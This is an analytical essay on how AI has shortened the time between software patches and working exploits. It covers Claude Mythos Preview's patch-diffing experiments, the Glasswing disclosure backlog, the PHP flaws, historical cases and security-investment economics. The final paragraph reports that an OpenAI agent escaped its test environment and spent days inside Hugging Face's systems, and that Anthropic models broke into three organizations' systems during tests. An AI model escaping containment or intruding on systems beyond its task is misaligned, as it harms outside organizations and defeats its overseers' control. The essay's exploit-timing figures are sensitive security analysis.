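This calculation treats every unpatched day as equally dangerous, but a newly published flaw is much less dangerous until somebody writes an exploit for it, and that delay used to protect people. Suppose an unpatched machine has the same chance of getting the fix each day, and the average wait is T days. If the exploit appears D days after the fix is released, machines are exposed to it for an average of T × e^(−D/T) days.

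| Average days to install a fix | Days open, if the exploit takes 30 days | Days open, if the exploit is immediate |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.1 | 7 |
| 30 | 11 | 30 |
| 180 | 152 | 180 |

The slowest organizations have the most exposure in both columns, but faster exploits affect them the least because they were already behind the attackers. An organization that patches in a week used to be nearly safe from N-days, but faster exploits increase its exposure about seventyfold.

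The effects of the two changes also multiply. The company that takes 30 days to install a fix used to be open to attack for 11 days per flaw. With ten times as many flaws and immediate exploits, it would have to install each fix in 1.1 days, 27 times as fast as before, to keep its total exposure the same.

Attackers use only a small share of the flaws open to them and often need just one, so exposure alone does not measure harm.

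### What a fix gives away

A fix has to change the program at the place where the flaw was. Anyone who has the old and new versions can compare them and work out what the change prevents. For example, if the new version refuses names longer than 256 characters, longer names probably caused a problem in the old one. The software's makers can keep their description of the flaw vague, but they cannot hide the change from people who have both versions.

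In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş measured attacks on software flaws before and after disclosure, using records from 11 million computers that ran Symantec's security software. They identified 18 flaws that attackers had used before anyone disclosed them. These early attacks went on for 312 days on average, and most reached few machines. After disclosure, the number of attacks on these flaws grew by a factor of between 2 and 100,000.

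This fits Rescorla's assumption that public exploitation usually does more damage than private exploitation. However, Bilge and Dumitraş could identify early attacks only from files that analysts later linked to the flaw, so they probably missed some quiet espionage. They also counted attacks rather than losses, and the security software presumably stopped many of those attacks.

Comparing versions used to be slow work for specialists. Anthropic cites an analysis by the security company Mandiant in which 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit. Anthropic's own experiments with Claude Mythos Preview suggest how much of that delay remains. For each of the 18 Firefox fixes, the model received the public code change and builds of the browser's JavaScript engine from before and after it. The researchers removed Mozilla's own test for the bug because it would have revealed too much.

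The model first had to write a file that crashed the old build and left the new one running. It did this for 14 of the 18 flaws, the first in about 12 minutes. It then had to turn the crash into an exploit that read a secret from a file outside the engine's reach. The first working exploit took just under an hour in total, and all eight took roughly 12 hours. The median fix in the experiment was public for 19 days before Firefox users received it.

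The eight Windows exploit chains cost $15,700 in computing, or about $2,000 each. Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages updates for companies, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a company's devices and doesn't force a restart until day 11.

These exploits are only parts of an attack. The Firefox tests used the JavaScript engine by itself, so a real attacker would still have to escape the browser's sandbox, and the Windows exploits help only someone who can already run code on the machine. But Epoch's tests of GLM-5.3 showed that restricting access to Mythos gave defenders only about half a year.

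People who report flaws are changing their rules as a result. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, used to give makers 90 days to produce a fix, then wait up to 30 more for users to install it before publishing the details. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) announced that the team would drop the extra 30 days because attackers can now get the details from the patch almost immediately. The team now treats the time from patch to exploit as zero, which Silvanovich calls "a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior".

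Project Zero is also shortening the first period, from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. Anthropic plans a 30-day period for serious flaws from January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). This period is getting shorter because the risk of rediscovery is growing.

Software makers warned Project Zero against shorter deadlines. If a deadline passes before a fix is ready, attackers learn about a flaw that nobody can patch yet. Makers might also rush to fix flaws that have deadlines and neglect worse ones that don't, or give up on a deadline they think they can't meet.

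### From report to patch

Project Glasswing gives the best public record of how long it takes to write fixes, at least for open-source software. As of May 22, 2026, Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, or 14%. Across all severity levels, maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 flaws.

Anthropic gave three explanations. Most reports were still within the 90 days it allows for a fix, so more patches were on the way. Anthropic had probably undercounted the patches, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. And many maintainers had more reports than they could handle. Some had asked Anthropic to slow down, and serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average.

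The later figures make the first explanation look inadequate. All 1,596 reports were more than 90 days old by late August, yet on November 2 Anthropic counted only 629 patches for reports of any date. Even if all of those patches were for reports from before May 22, 967 of the early reports would still have no patch that Anthropic knew about. Some of the 967 were presumably duplicates or false alarms, because Anthropic had sent 1,129 reports unvetted at the maintainers' request.

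The backlog also grew. Between the two dates, the total number of reports rose by 3,491 and the number of patches by 532, which works out at about 21 reports and 3 patches a day. (Those are open-source projects only. Glasswing as a whole had verified at least 129,000 flaws by October, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).)

The security company VulnCheck disputes these figures. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared Anthropic's public dashboard of totals with its public ledger of individual findings. The dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, but the ledger showed only 202. Claude had also overrated severity again. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

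VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the ledger marked 217 findings as fixed by November, only 15 more than in September, although Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings in between. It also lists 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

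Some of the mismatch may come from bookkeeping. The ledger had received only two bulk updates by September, so it probably lags behind the dashboard. But whether maintainers have patched 217 flaws or 629, they have fixed only a small part of the 5,087. The duplicates and rejected reports matter more. If many of the reports are wrong or redundant, fewer real flaws are waiting for a patch than the backlog suggests, but overloaded volunteers are spending their time on reports that protect nobody.

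As long as the list doesn't leak, a flaw in this backlog is about as dangerous as it was before Anthropic found it, because attackers would still have to find it themselves. Slow patching therefore mostly delays the benefit of depletion. The new danger starts when the patch comes out. For open-source code, releasing the patch is only the first of several steps. A company that built the code into its router or payment system must then add the patch to its own product and get customers to install the update.

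Organizations that control their own code have moved much faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a tool for scanning and fixing code, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes the difference mainly to the fact that a company can change its own software directly, while open-source patches usually depend on volunteers and a disclosure process. Mozilla, which has paid engineers and its own release system, fixed hundreds of flaws in one month.

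### What attackers have done so far

If repairs were arriving far behind attacks, attackers should be exploiting many more flaws. *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era*, a report from Google's threat intelligence group (Grunewald, Mazumdar and Vanderlee), examines the record from January 2025 to August 2026. The number of flaws disclosed each month doubled during 2026, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Google saw attackers exploit only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed this year, according to *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026).

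Exploitation did rise, though. Google recorded 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, more than the 127 in all of 2025. It rated 75 of them as high risk, up from 28 in 2025, so the monthly rate of high-risk flaws quadrupled.

Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, gives the monthly averages, which show where the growth came from:

| Exploited flaws per month | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
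|---|---|---|
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 |
| All exploited flaws | 10.5 | 18 |
| Remainder, mostly N-days | 2.5 | 7 |

N-days nearly tripled while zero-days rose by about a third. We would expect this pattern if AI has made it easier to build exploits from patches, which Google's researchers suggest only as a possible explanation. The pattern may not last, since zero-days jumped to 22 in August alone.

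In one case, a discovery meant to help defenders led directly to attacks on users who were slow to patch. An AI research agent from a company called Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust, software that lets support staff log in to other people's computers. Within four days of the public disclosure, one group of attackers was exploiting the flaw, and within a week five more groups were too. They stole data and installed programs that mine cryptocurrency.

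Such cases still look rare. Poireault (2026) reported in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* that in July a VulnCheck researcher judged that AI was helping people find flaws more than exploit them. By November VulnCheck had linked 442 published flaws to Anthropic and found that two had been exploited. That is about twice the overall rate in Google's data, but two cases are far too few to support a conclusion.

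Attackers also use AI to find new flaws. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first time Google caught an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped develop. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google thinks it may have prevented this by finding the exploit first.

So exposure has probably grown much faster than exploitation. Attackers already had more open flaws than they could use, and the other steps of an attack still take time and money. This is some comfort for now, but AI agents are getting better at those steps too. The figures count flaws rather than victims, so we can't tell from them whether total losses rose more or less than the number of flaws.

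### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The programming language PHP runs about 70% of websites. In 2024 researchers found several bugs in it that looked worrying, but nobody could exploit them, so they went unfixed. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that in 2026 the security company Calif, working with AI, built exploits from these bugs that could take over a server. Developers had reasonably set the bugs aside, but they became critical vulnerabilities without any change to the code.

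Calif alerted the foundation that maintains PHP, and months of secret preparation followed. The largest web hosting companies got the patches first. On October 20 the maintainers warned everyone to get ready, and on October 21 they released the update.

Many operators took their services offline rather than count on patching in time. Krebs (2026), in *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today*, cites a Reuters report that government websites in Europe and elsewhere went offline that day. Banks, airlines and railways from Japan to Finland also shut down online services while they patched, according to Evertiq's *Websites taken offline worldwide as operators rush to patch PHP flaws* (2026), and attempts to exploit the flaws ran into the millions.

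Most of the early attempts seem to have failed. *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities* (Greig, 2026) quotes the security company watchTowr, which saw attackers testing tools they had written with AI but had not yet seen a successful break-in. By October 30, the expected wave of mass hacking had not come, according to Whittaker. Amazon saw some exploitation before the public release, so at least one skilled group had either stolen the details or found the flaws independently.

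Repairs reached much of the web before the attacks did. But that took months of coordination for two flaws, and nobody could organize the same effort for each of the 10,740 flaws disclosed in August. Whittaker also thinks luck played a part, because the two flaws were hard to exploit. The outages also did harm. Taking a server offline cuts its exposure to zero, but people can't buy train tickets on a website that is down, whether an attacker or the railway shut it down.

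Many servers also remained unpatched. Every PHP version from the past decade has at least one of the two flaws, and the project no longer updates version 8.1 or earlier. Anyone running a site on one of these older versions has to upgrade, which can break the site, or find someone else to adapt the fix.

### WannaCry and the machines nobody updates

The best-known attack to exploit a flaw that many people hadn't patched is WannaCry, ransomware that spread by itself between Windows machines. On March 14, 2017, Microsoft published a patch for the flaw WannaCry would later use. A month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers released a working exploit, apparently taken from the US National Security Agency. WannaCry appeared on May 12, 59 days after the patch.

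Within days it had infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted at least a third of the National Health Service's hospital trusts, which canceled thousands of appointments. Britain's National Audit Office later found that the infected organizations were all running unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows, although the health service's technical arm had told them to patch in March and April.

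The attackers behind WannaCry needed a leaked government exploit, and their victims had almost two months to install a free patch. In 2026, an attacker can get a comparable exploit for some flaws within hours of the patch's release. Such an attack would also hit organizations that patched in time in 2017, since very few large organizations update every machine in a day.

A machine that never gets updates becomes less safe each time a fix for its software is published, because attackers can read about the flaw instead of having to find it. Medical devices, factory control systems and household gadgets often go without updates. Some run around the clock and can't stop for an update, and others accept software only from a manufacturer that may no longer provide any.

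Obscurity used to protect many of these devices. If only a few hundred clinics owned a certain infusion pump, no criminal would pay an expert to spend weeks developing an exploit for it. At $2,000, the exploit might be worth the money. The same goes for software that only small organizations use.

Another fifty known holes may make little difference to a machine that has gone years without an update, because it already has plenty and an attacker needs only one. The larger losses probably fall on organizations that patch slowly. For example, a monthly visit from an outside technician used to be a reasonable arrangement for a small clinic, but the clinic could lose most of its protection without changing anything it does.

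Well-run software could become much safer while total harm still rises. If 90% of machines patch within a day and 10% never do, publishing fixes for 1,000 flaws removes those flaws from most machines but also documents them for anyone attacking the rest. Whether the world is safer depends on what the unpatched 10% are connected to. Some small organizations will move their systems to large providers that patch for them, though that concentrates risk in those providers.

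### Closing the gap faster

Automatic updates help most where a maker can reach its users directly. Mozilla recently began releasing small Firefox updates about once a week instead of once a month. If fixes arrive evenly and each goes out in the next release, the average wait falls from about 15 days to 3.5. That is still much longer than the hour Mythos Preview needed for its first exploit. A maker could close this part of the gap by keeping the fix out of the public code until release day.

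Many organizations delay updates to test them first, which is reasonable because a faulty update can crash their systems. In July 2024 an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, including many in hospitals and airports. Faster exploits make each day of testing riskier, so organizations should spend less time testing than they used to, but they should still test.

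Defenders can sometimes block an attack without installing the patch. On the day of the PHP release, the internet company Cloudflare set its firewalls to filter out attempts to exploit the flaws, which protected sites whose owners had not yet updated. A hospital can similarly protect an old scanner by cutting it off from the internet and from most of the hospital's network. These measures are the best available for devices that cannot be patched, though somebody has to know that the device is there.

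AI can also write the patches. Companies' fixes for 2,100 flaws in three weeks show that this works when the owner of the code also decides what goes into it. In volunteer projects, somebody still has to check that the patch removes the flaw and breaks nothing else. The PHP foundation told Reuters that bug reports were rising while its number of contributors stayed about the same, according to Whittaker. A patch that arrives with the report saves a maintainer some work, but a bad one adds to it. Faster patch-writing shortens the secret period but not the wait for installation, and it may lengthen the list of N-days that slow organizations have to deal with.

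The US government responded in July 2026 by launching Gold Eagle, a clearing house to collect reports of flaws from government and industry, pick out the most urgent and coordinate repairs. It brings together the White House, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Treasury and Defense departments with open-source organizations and operators of critical infrastructure. Its role is mainly coordination, and it does not order companies to fix anything, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). At the launch, the government had not specified how it would protect the data, an important omission because Gold Eagle would hold a central list of unfixed flaws.

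*CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that in August CISA and the Treasury added a tool that identifies duplicate reports and helps check whether the reported vulnerabilities are real. This could save maintainers considerable time, given how many duplicates the Linux developers and Anthropic have handled. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought that the government had promised too much but that Gold Eagle might help organizations decide what to patch first.

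If attackers use one flaw in 431, a company that knew which 1% they were most likely to use could rush 10 of its 1,000 monthly fixes and install the rest at its usual pace. But the old ways of predicting which flaws attackers will use are becoming less reliable. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws in Anthropic's experiment as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview wrote code that triggered crashes for 13 of them. Microsoft's ratings may still predict which flaws attackers will choose to exploit, but they are a poor guide to which ones attackers could exploit.

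## Do visible attacks make defenders invest earlier?

A clinic that takes a month to install a fix may have nobody to do it sooner, or it may have decided that speed isn't worth the money. Cheap attacks could change that decision. A run of small break-ins might push owners and software makers to make repairs they would otherwise have put off until something much worse happened. That would reduce harm even if the flaws never ran out.

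Visible attacks can improve safety by prompting earlier investment only if defenders were spending too little before, since otherwise the extra money is wasted. The attack also has to change what defenders know or what they stand to lose. They then have to respond with a lasting fix, but spending that follows a scare often fades with it, as it has after pandemics. Finally, the fix has to come before the worst attack. Almost everyone invests after a disaster, so an example of an attack that led to better security is weak evidence unless the dates show that the fix came in time.

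### Who pays when security fails

Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) argued that security often fails because the people who could prevent a loss do not bear it. In one of his examples, cash machines, a bank in the United States had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless it could show that the customer was wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, so the banks grew careless and eventually suffered waves of fraud. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud, because they spent the money better.

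The economist Hal Varian made a similar point about home computers. People might pay $100 for software that protects their own files, but they won't pay even $1 to stop criminals from using their machine to attack Amazon. In *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004), Varian analyzed systems shared by several parties. If safety depends on everyone's combined effort, the party with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work and the rest do nothing. If it depends on the weakest link, the party with the least to gain sets the level for everybody.

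A firm's own losses from a cyber incident are often modest. Sasha Romanosky's *Examining the costs and causes of cyber incidents* (2016) put the typical cost at under $200,000, about the same as the firm's annual spending on IT security. This figure excludes most of its customers' losses.

So there is good reason to think defenders underinvest. But the same reasoning casts doubt on the claim that visible attacks make them invest earlier. A firm hit by an attack that mostly hurts other people learns that its systems are weak but gains little reason to pay for better ones.

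### The machine that broke DES

The US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977, and banks around the world came to rely on it. Its keys were 56 bits long, so there were about 72 quadrillion possible keys. That same year, the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine could try every key in about a day. In 1993 Michael Wiener published a design for a $1 million machine that would find a key in three and a half hours on average.

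These were only designs, and officials could still talk as if breaking DES were impractical. In June 1998 Robert Litt of the Justice Department cited a case in which 14,000 Pentium computers had taken four months to decrypt one message. A month later the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, unveiled a machine that cost less than $250,000 and tried about 90 billion keys a second. At that rate, trying every key takes nine days, so finding the right one takes about four and a half on average. The machine took 56 hours to find the key to a message that a security company had set as a public challenge.

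The government had begun looking for a replacement for DES in January 1997, eighteen months before this machine, so the machine did not prompt that search. It plausibly sped up the move away from DES in the meantime. In October 1999 the standards agency NIST told federal agencies to use Triple DES, which applies the cipher three times, and to keep single DES only in older systems. That decision had other causes too, because volunteers pooling their computers over the internet had already broken two DES challenge messages.

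The fix was lasting but slow. NIST withdrew the DES encryption standard in 2005. In 2012 Moxie Marlinspike and David Hulton showed that a Microsoft login protocol, which many companies used for remote access, still depended on a single DES key that special hardware could find within a day. No catastrophe is known to have come first, but an eavesdropper who had built such a machine would have been unlikely to disclose it.

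### Firesheep and the encrypted web

In 2010 many websites encrypted only their login page. Once someone had logged in, the site gave their browser a cookie, a short string that identified them, and the browser sent it unencrypted with every request. Anyone on the same open Wi-Fi network could copy the cookie and use the account.

Security people knew this well. Robert Graham had demonstrated the attack with his own tools at a conference in 2007, but most sites changed nothing. In October 2010 Eric Butler released Firesheep, a free add-on for the Firefox browser that listed people logged in nearby and let the user open any of their accounts with a double click. People downloaded it more than 100,000 times in about a day.

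Facebook offered users full encryption in January 2011, and Twitter did so in March. The timing suggests that Firesheep mattered, but other attacks may have contributed. Someone in Tunisia was stealing Facebook passwords on a national scale that January, and Google had encrypted Gmail by default a year earlier, just after disclosing that attackers from China had broken into its systems. Facebook didn't make encryption the default for everyone until 2013.

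Most of the web took longer. In late 2015 Firefox was loading only about 40% of pages over encrypted connections, and the share passed half in January 2017. By then Edward Snowden had revealed how much traffic intelligence agencies collected, Google had begun to favor encrypted sites in its search results, and a nonprofit called Let's Encrypt was giving away the certificates that sites need for encryption. Firesheep probably led a few large sites to adopt encryption a year or more earlier than they would have otherwise. Smaller sites switched once encryption was free and going without it could hurt their search ranking.

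This is still a fairly good case for the argument because each attack did limited damage, victims could see what had happened, and the companies responsible could fix the problem themselves.

### The worms before Microsoft's memo

In July 2001 the worm Code Red (a worm is a program that spreads by itself) infected about 359,000 computers in under fourteen hours through a flaw in Microsoft's web server. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier. Another worm, Nimda, followed in September, and the research firm Gartner soon advised companies hit by both worms to look for a different web server.

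That advice may have mattered as much as the worms. Customers had paid for most of the cleanup, so Microsoft had little to lose until those customers threatened to leave. On January 15, 2002, Bill Gates sent all employees a memo telling them to put security ahead of new features, citing the previous year's viruses as a reason. Microsoft then had some 8,500 Windows developers work only on security for about two months. Of the three cases, this one has the clearest evidence that attacks led to investment, although Gates also cited the September 11 attacks and Microsoft already had smaller security programs under way.

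But Microsoft didn't turn on the Windows firewall by default until August 2004, three years after the Code Red worm. In the meantime, the Slammer worm reached most of its vulnerable targets within ten minutes in January 2003, and Blaster followed that August. None of these worms was designed to erase its victims' disks. If their authors had written them to do so, as they could have, the firewall change would have come well after the disaster.

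In *Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing*, security consultant Elze (2026) sees the same pattern across several decades. Cheap attacks on exposed services and browser plug-ins declined when vendors redesigned the software, and attackers moved on to abusing office macros and scripts. Thieves who stole card numbers from shop tills lost much of their income when chip cards and stronger encryption made the numbers less useful. These cases are decent support for the idea that cheap attacks lead to lasting fixes, but Elze recounts that Target, Home Depot and other retailers suffered huge thefts before stolen card numbers lost their value.

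### What deadlines and breaches change

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), by Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and colleagues, compared how quickly vendors released patches before and after a flaw became public. Disclosure made vendors nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. If that chance is constant from day to day, disclosure would cut an average wait of 100 days to about 40.

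In a companion model by Arora, Telang and Hao Xu (2008), some pressure is useful because vendors usually take longer to patch than is best overall. A vendor pays for developing the patch but bears only part of what customers lose while they wait. Someone who can set a disclosure date, such as a public coordination center, can shorten the wait by allowing the vendor less time, though in the model immediate disclosure is usually too harsh.

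The threat of publishing a flaw can push vendors to fix it without being carried out. By mid-2019, vendors had met the deadline for fixing about 96% of the flaws that Google's Project Zero reported to them. They were responding to the prospect of publication, and in most of these cases attackers learned nothing until a patch existed. But all of this evidence concerns how fast vendors repair known flaws, and it is little help in judging whether they write better software next time.

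Studies of how organizations respond to a breach have mixed findings. In *What is the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms?* (2018), Shinichi Kamiya, Jun-Koo Kang, Jungmin Kim and colleagues found that companies cut their chief executives' bonuses and strengthened risk management after an attack. Sung Choi and Eric Johnson (2019), however, linked a data breach to a 64% rise in a hospital's annual advertising spending, presumably to win back patients. Juhee Kwon and Johnson (2014) found that healthcare organizations' security investments were more cost-effective at preventing later breaches when made before a failure than after one.

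This year's evidence on speed isn't good either. Aspen Digital reports that, despite months of alarming news, the median time to fully resolve a flaw on the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities has risen from 32 days to 43. That may partly reflect the surge in flaws rather than a lack of effort.

### When more danger means less spending

A formal model suggests that a firm may respond to a greater threat by giving up. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002), Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb asked how much a firm should spend if it cares only about its own losses. An attacker who breaks in costs the firm L. With no extra spending, a break-in has probability v, and spending z lowers that probability to S(z, v). The firm chooses the z that minimizes

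z + S(z, v) × L.

For the two families of breach function that Gordon and Loeb analyzed, the best z is never more than 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss v × L. The first dollars prevent more harm than later ones, so the firm stops well before its spending matches its expected loss. The limit depends on the shape of the function. Jan Willemson (2006) constructed one that satisfied their general conditions and justified spending as much as 50% of the expected loss.

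In one of the two families, the probability of a break-in after the firm spends z on security is S = v^(αz + 1), where v is the probability with no spending and α measures how productive the spending is. Suppose a break-in would cost the firm $10 million, and α is 1 when z is in millions of dollars. Each additional million spent then multiplies the remaining probability by v.

| Chance of a break-in with no spending | Expected loss | Best spending | Chance of a break-in afterwards |
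|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $2.0 million | $0.73 million | 6% |
| 50% | $5.0 million | $1.79 million | 14% |
| 75% | $7.5 million | $2.67 million | 35% |
| 85% | $8.5 million | $1.99 million | 62% |
| 90% | $9.0 million | Nothing | 90% |

If cheap attacks raise the chance of a break-in from 50% to 75%, the firm spends about 50% more, consistent with the argument. But if they raise it to 90%, the firm spends nothing, because the first $1 million would reduce the chance only to 81%, saving $0.9 million in expected losses.

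The gap is wider when other people lose money too. Suppose the same break-in costs outsiders another $40 million. At a 90% chance of a break-in, spending about $14.8 million on security would be best for everyone together, but the firm still spends nothing. A visible attack doesn't fix that unless it also changes who pays, through liability, regulation or customers who leave.

In the other family, S = v/(αz + 1)^β, a given amount of spending cuts the chance of a break-in by the same proportion however vulnerable the firm is, so spending never falls as the danger grows. The right function depends on the firm. A clinic full of machines that nobody can update looks like the bottom row of the table, but a cloud provider with its own engineers probably doesn't.

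In the same model, if AI makes each dollar of security spending twice as productive, the firm facing a 90% chance should spend about $3.0 million instead of nothing. So whether cheap attacks lead to investment depends a good deal on whether defense gets cheaper too.

### The cryptography findings of late 2026

Cryptography is a current test case, because experts have known for years that much of the world's encryption needs to be replaced. Most of the web protects connections with RSA or elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer could break. NIST has approved replacements called ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which rely on hard problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Many organizations have put off switching because it is expensive now and the quantum computer may be years away.

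Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at codebreaking, because new standards were still replacing old ones.

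Two separate sets of findings followed, and many people confused them. On November 30, Anthropic published research on lattices, including a new quantum attack on certain structured lattices. According to *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), the attack would need a quantum computer of "astronomical proportions" to threaten deployed systems. It did not improve attacks by ordinary computers on mainstream lattice schemes.

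The other findings are still secret. On December 2 the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the US government and protects its classified systems, urged the operators of those systems to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption, citing private disclosures from AI companies. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), eight large technology companies backed the call, while the NSA and other agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". On December 5 Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect the new standards.

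They did not name the algorithms. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) inferred from the NSA's advice that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought.

Some defenders reacted quickly. On December 3, Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) that from March 15, 2027, Chrome would stop trusting certificate authorities, the organizations that vouch for websites' identities, if their keys use a common 256-bit curve called P-256. That gave the authorities 102 days. The rule covers about one in four unexpired web certificates, according to Hurst (2026), in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, though nearly all of those will expire before the deadline anyway. Anthropic and OpenAI moved their migration from several years away to the first half of 2027. Cloudflare moved its target from 2029 to 2027, according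 to BagheeraAltered (2026), in *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won't say where*.

Earlier in 2026, an executive order had already moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*), so the findings were not the only cause. But Google announced Chrome's date a day after the NSA's warning and described it as a response to increased urgency. The fix is only partly lasting, because certificate authorities can satisfy Chrome by switching to RSA or a larger curve, which Valsorda regards as a stopgap.

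*NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces the NSA's announcement, which warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt it later. New encryption protects only what people send after they adopt it, so it is already too late to protect some secrets.

In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) warns that a rushed migration costs far more than a planned one and can take down important systems. He blames the secrecy for much of the panic, because organizations can't tell which systems to fix first.

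### Should the research itself slow down?

The government also tried to control the research. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that officials had been talking privately with the labs since the summer and asked them to pause, though it was unclear whether all of them did. A Reuters story in Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cites unnamed sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused at the NSA's request, and that the agency was considering security clearances for researchers and a first look at any important result. The NSA has since disputed the reports, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). The joint statement mentioned restricted access and new safeguards on the companies' models but no pause.

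Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, wants researchers to be careful about disclosure without doing less research. She supports coordinating with governments and giving defenders time when a discovery threatens systems in use. But people trust an encryption method because many experts have tried to break it and failed, and she argues that no country or small group of labs can keep mathematical discoveries to itself. (She also co-founded a company that sells encryption products.)

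Much depends on how soon a rival would find the same thing. One of the Reuters sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months. If Chinese labs keep working, that uses up about two-thirds of a lead that some estimates put at only 90 days. If a rival would otherwise need years, the greater danger is theft, and VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work. Two labs separately found weaknesses within a few months, which supports Goldwasser's view, though they didn't say in their statement whether they found the same ones.

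### Can a harmless demonstration do the same job?

In the cryptography case, defenders changed their plans without any known attack. The DES machine was also harmless, since it decrypted only a puzzle that a company had set. If demonstrations like these are enough to make defenders invest earlier, hostile attacks do damage without adding any benefit.

Suppose that neglecting a weakness would eventually cause 100 units of damage. If a demonstration persuades half of the defenders to fix it, 50 units remain. Real attacks would persuade 80% of them and leave only 20, but if the attacks themselves cause 40 units of damage, the total is 60. In this example, real attacks lead to less total damage than a demonstration only if they cause less than 30 units themselves.

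The usual reply is that people ignore warnings until somebody gets hurt. Websites ignored Graham's demonstration in 2007 and acted after Firesheep made the same attack available to everyone. Also in 2007, government engineers in Idaho destroyed a diesel generator by sending it malicious commands, to show what hackers could do to the power grid. More than three years later, the body that sets reliability standards for North American utilities was still issuing recommendations on how to prevent such an attack. In August 2026, more than 100 companies warned that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). It is too early to say how many organizations heeded that warning.

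The history of MD5 is mixed evidence that visible attacks make defenders invest earlier. MD5 condenses a file into a short fingerprint, which certificate authorities used when signing certificates. Researchers showed in 2004 that two files could share a fingerprint, but some authorities kept using MD5. In December 2008, a team led by Alexander Sotirov and Marc Stevens used about 200 PlayStation 3 consoles to forge a certificate that could have been used to vouch for any website. They gave it an expiry date in the past to prevent misuse and withheld the details of their method. The authority they had targeted stopped using MD5 within hours.

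However, a Microsoft licensing service went on using MD5. In 2012 analysts discovered Flame, a spying program that had used a forged Microsoft certificate to pose as a Windows update. Flame's developers had created their own version of the attack, so withholding the method had not stopped a capable attacker. The demonstration had led the company it embarrassed to stop using MD5, but it had not led Microsoft to fix an obscure service.

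Nobody has directly compared harmless demonstrations with real attacks, and the few cases people remember are a poor sample. Arora's results come from public disclosure, which informs attackers as well as vendors. Project Zero's record is better evidence for harmless demonstrations because most vendors acted before publication, but they expected publication to follow. A demonstration with no deadline or consequence would probably achieve less.

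Demonstrations can also get out of control. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing whether its models could exploit software, one of its agents escaped the test environment. According to Aspen Digital, the agent spent about two and a half days inside the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then found that its own models had broken into three organizations' systems during tests.

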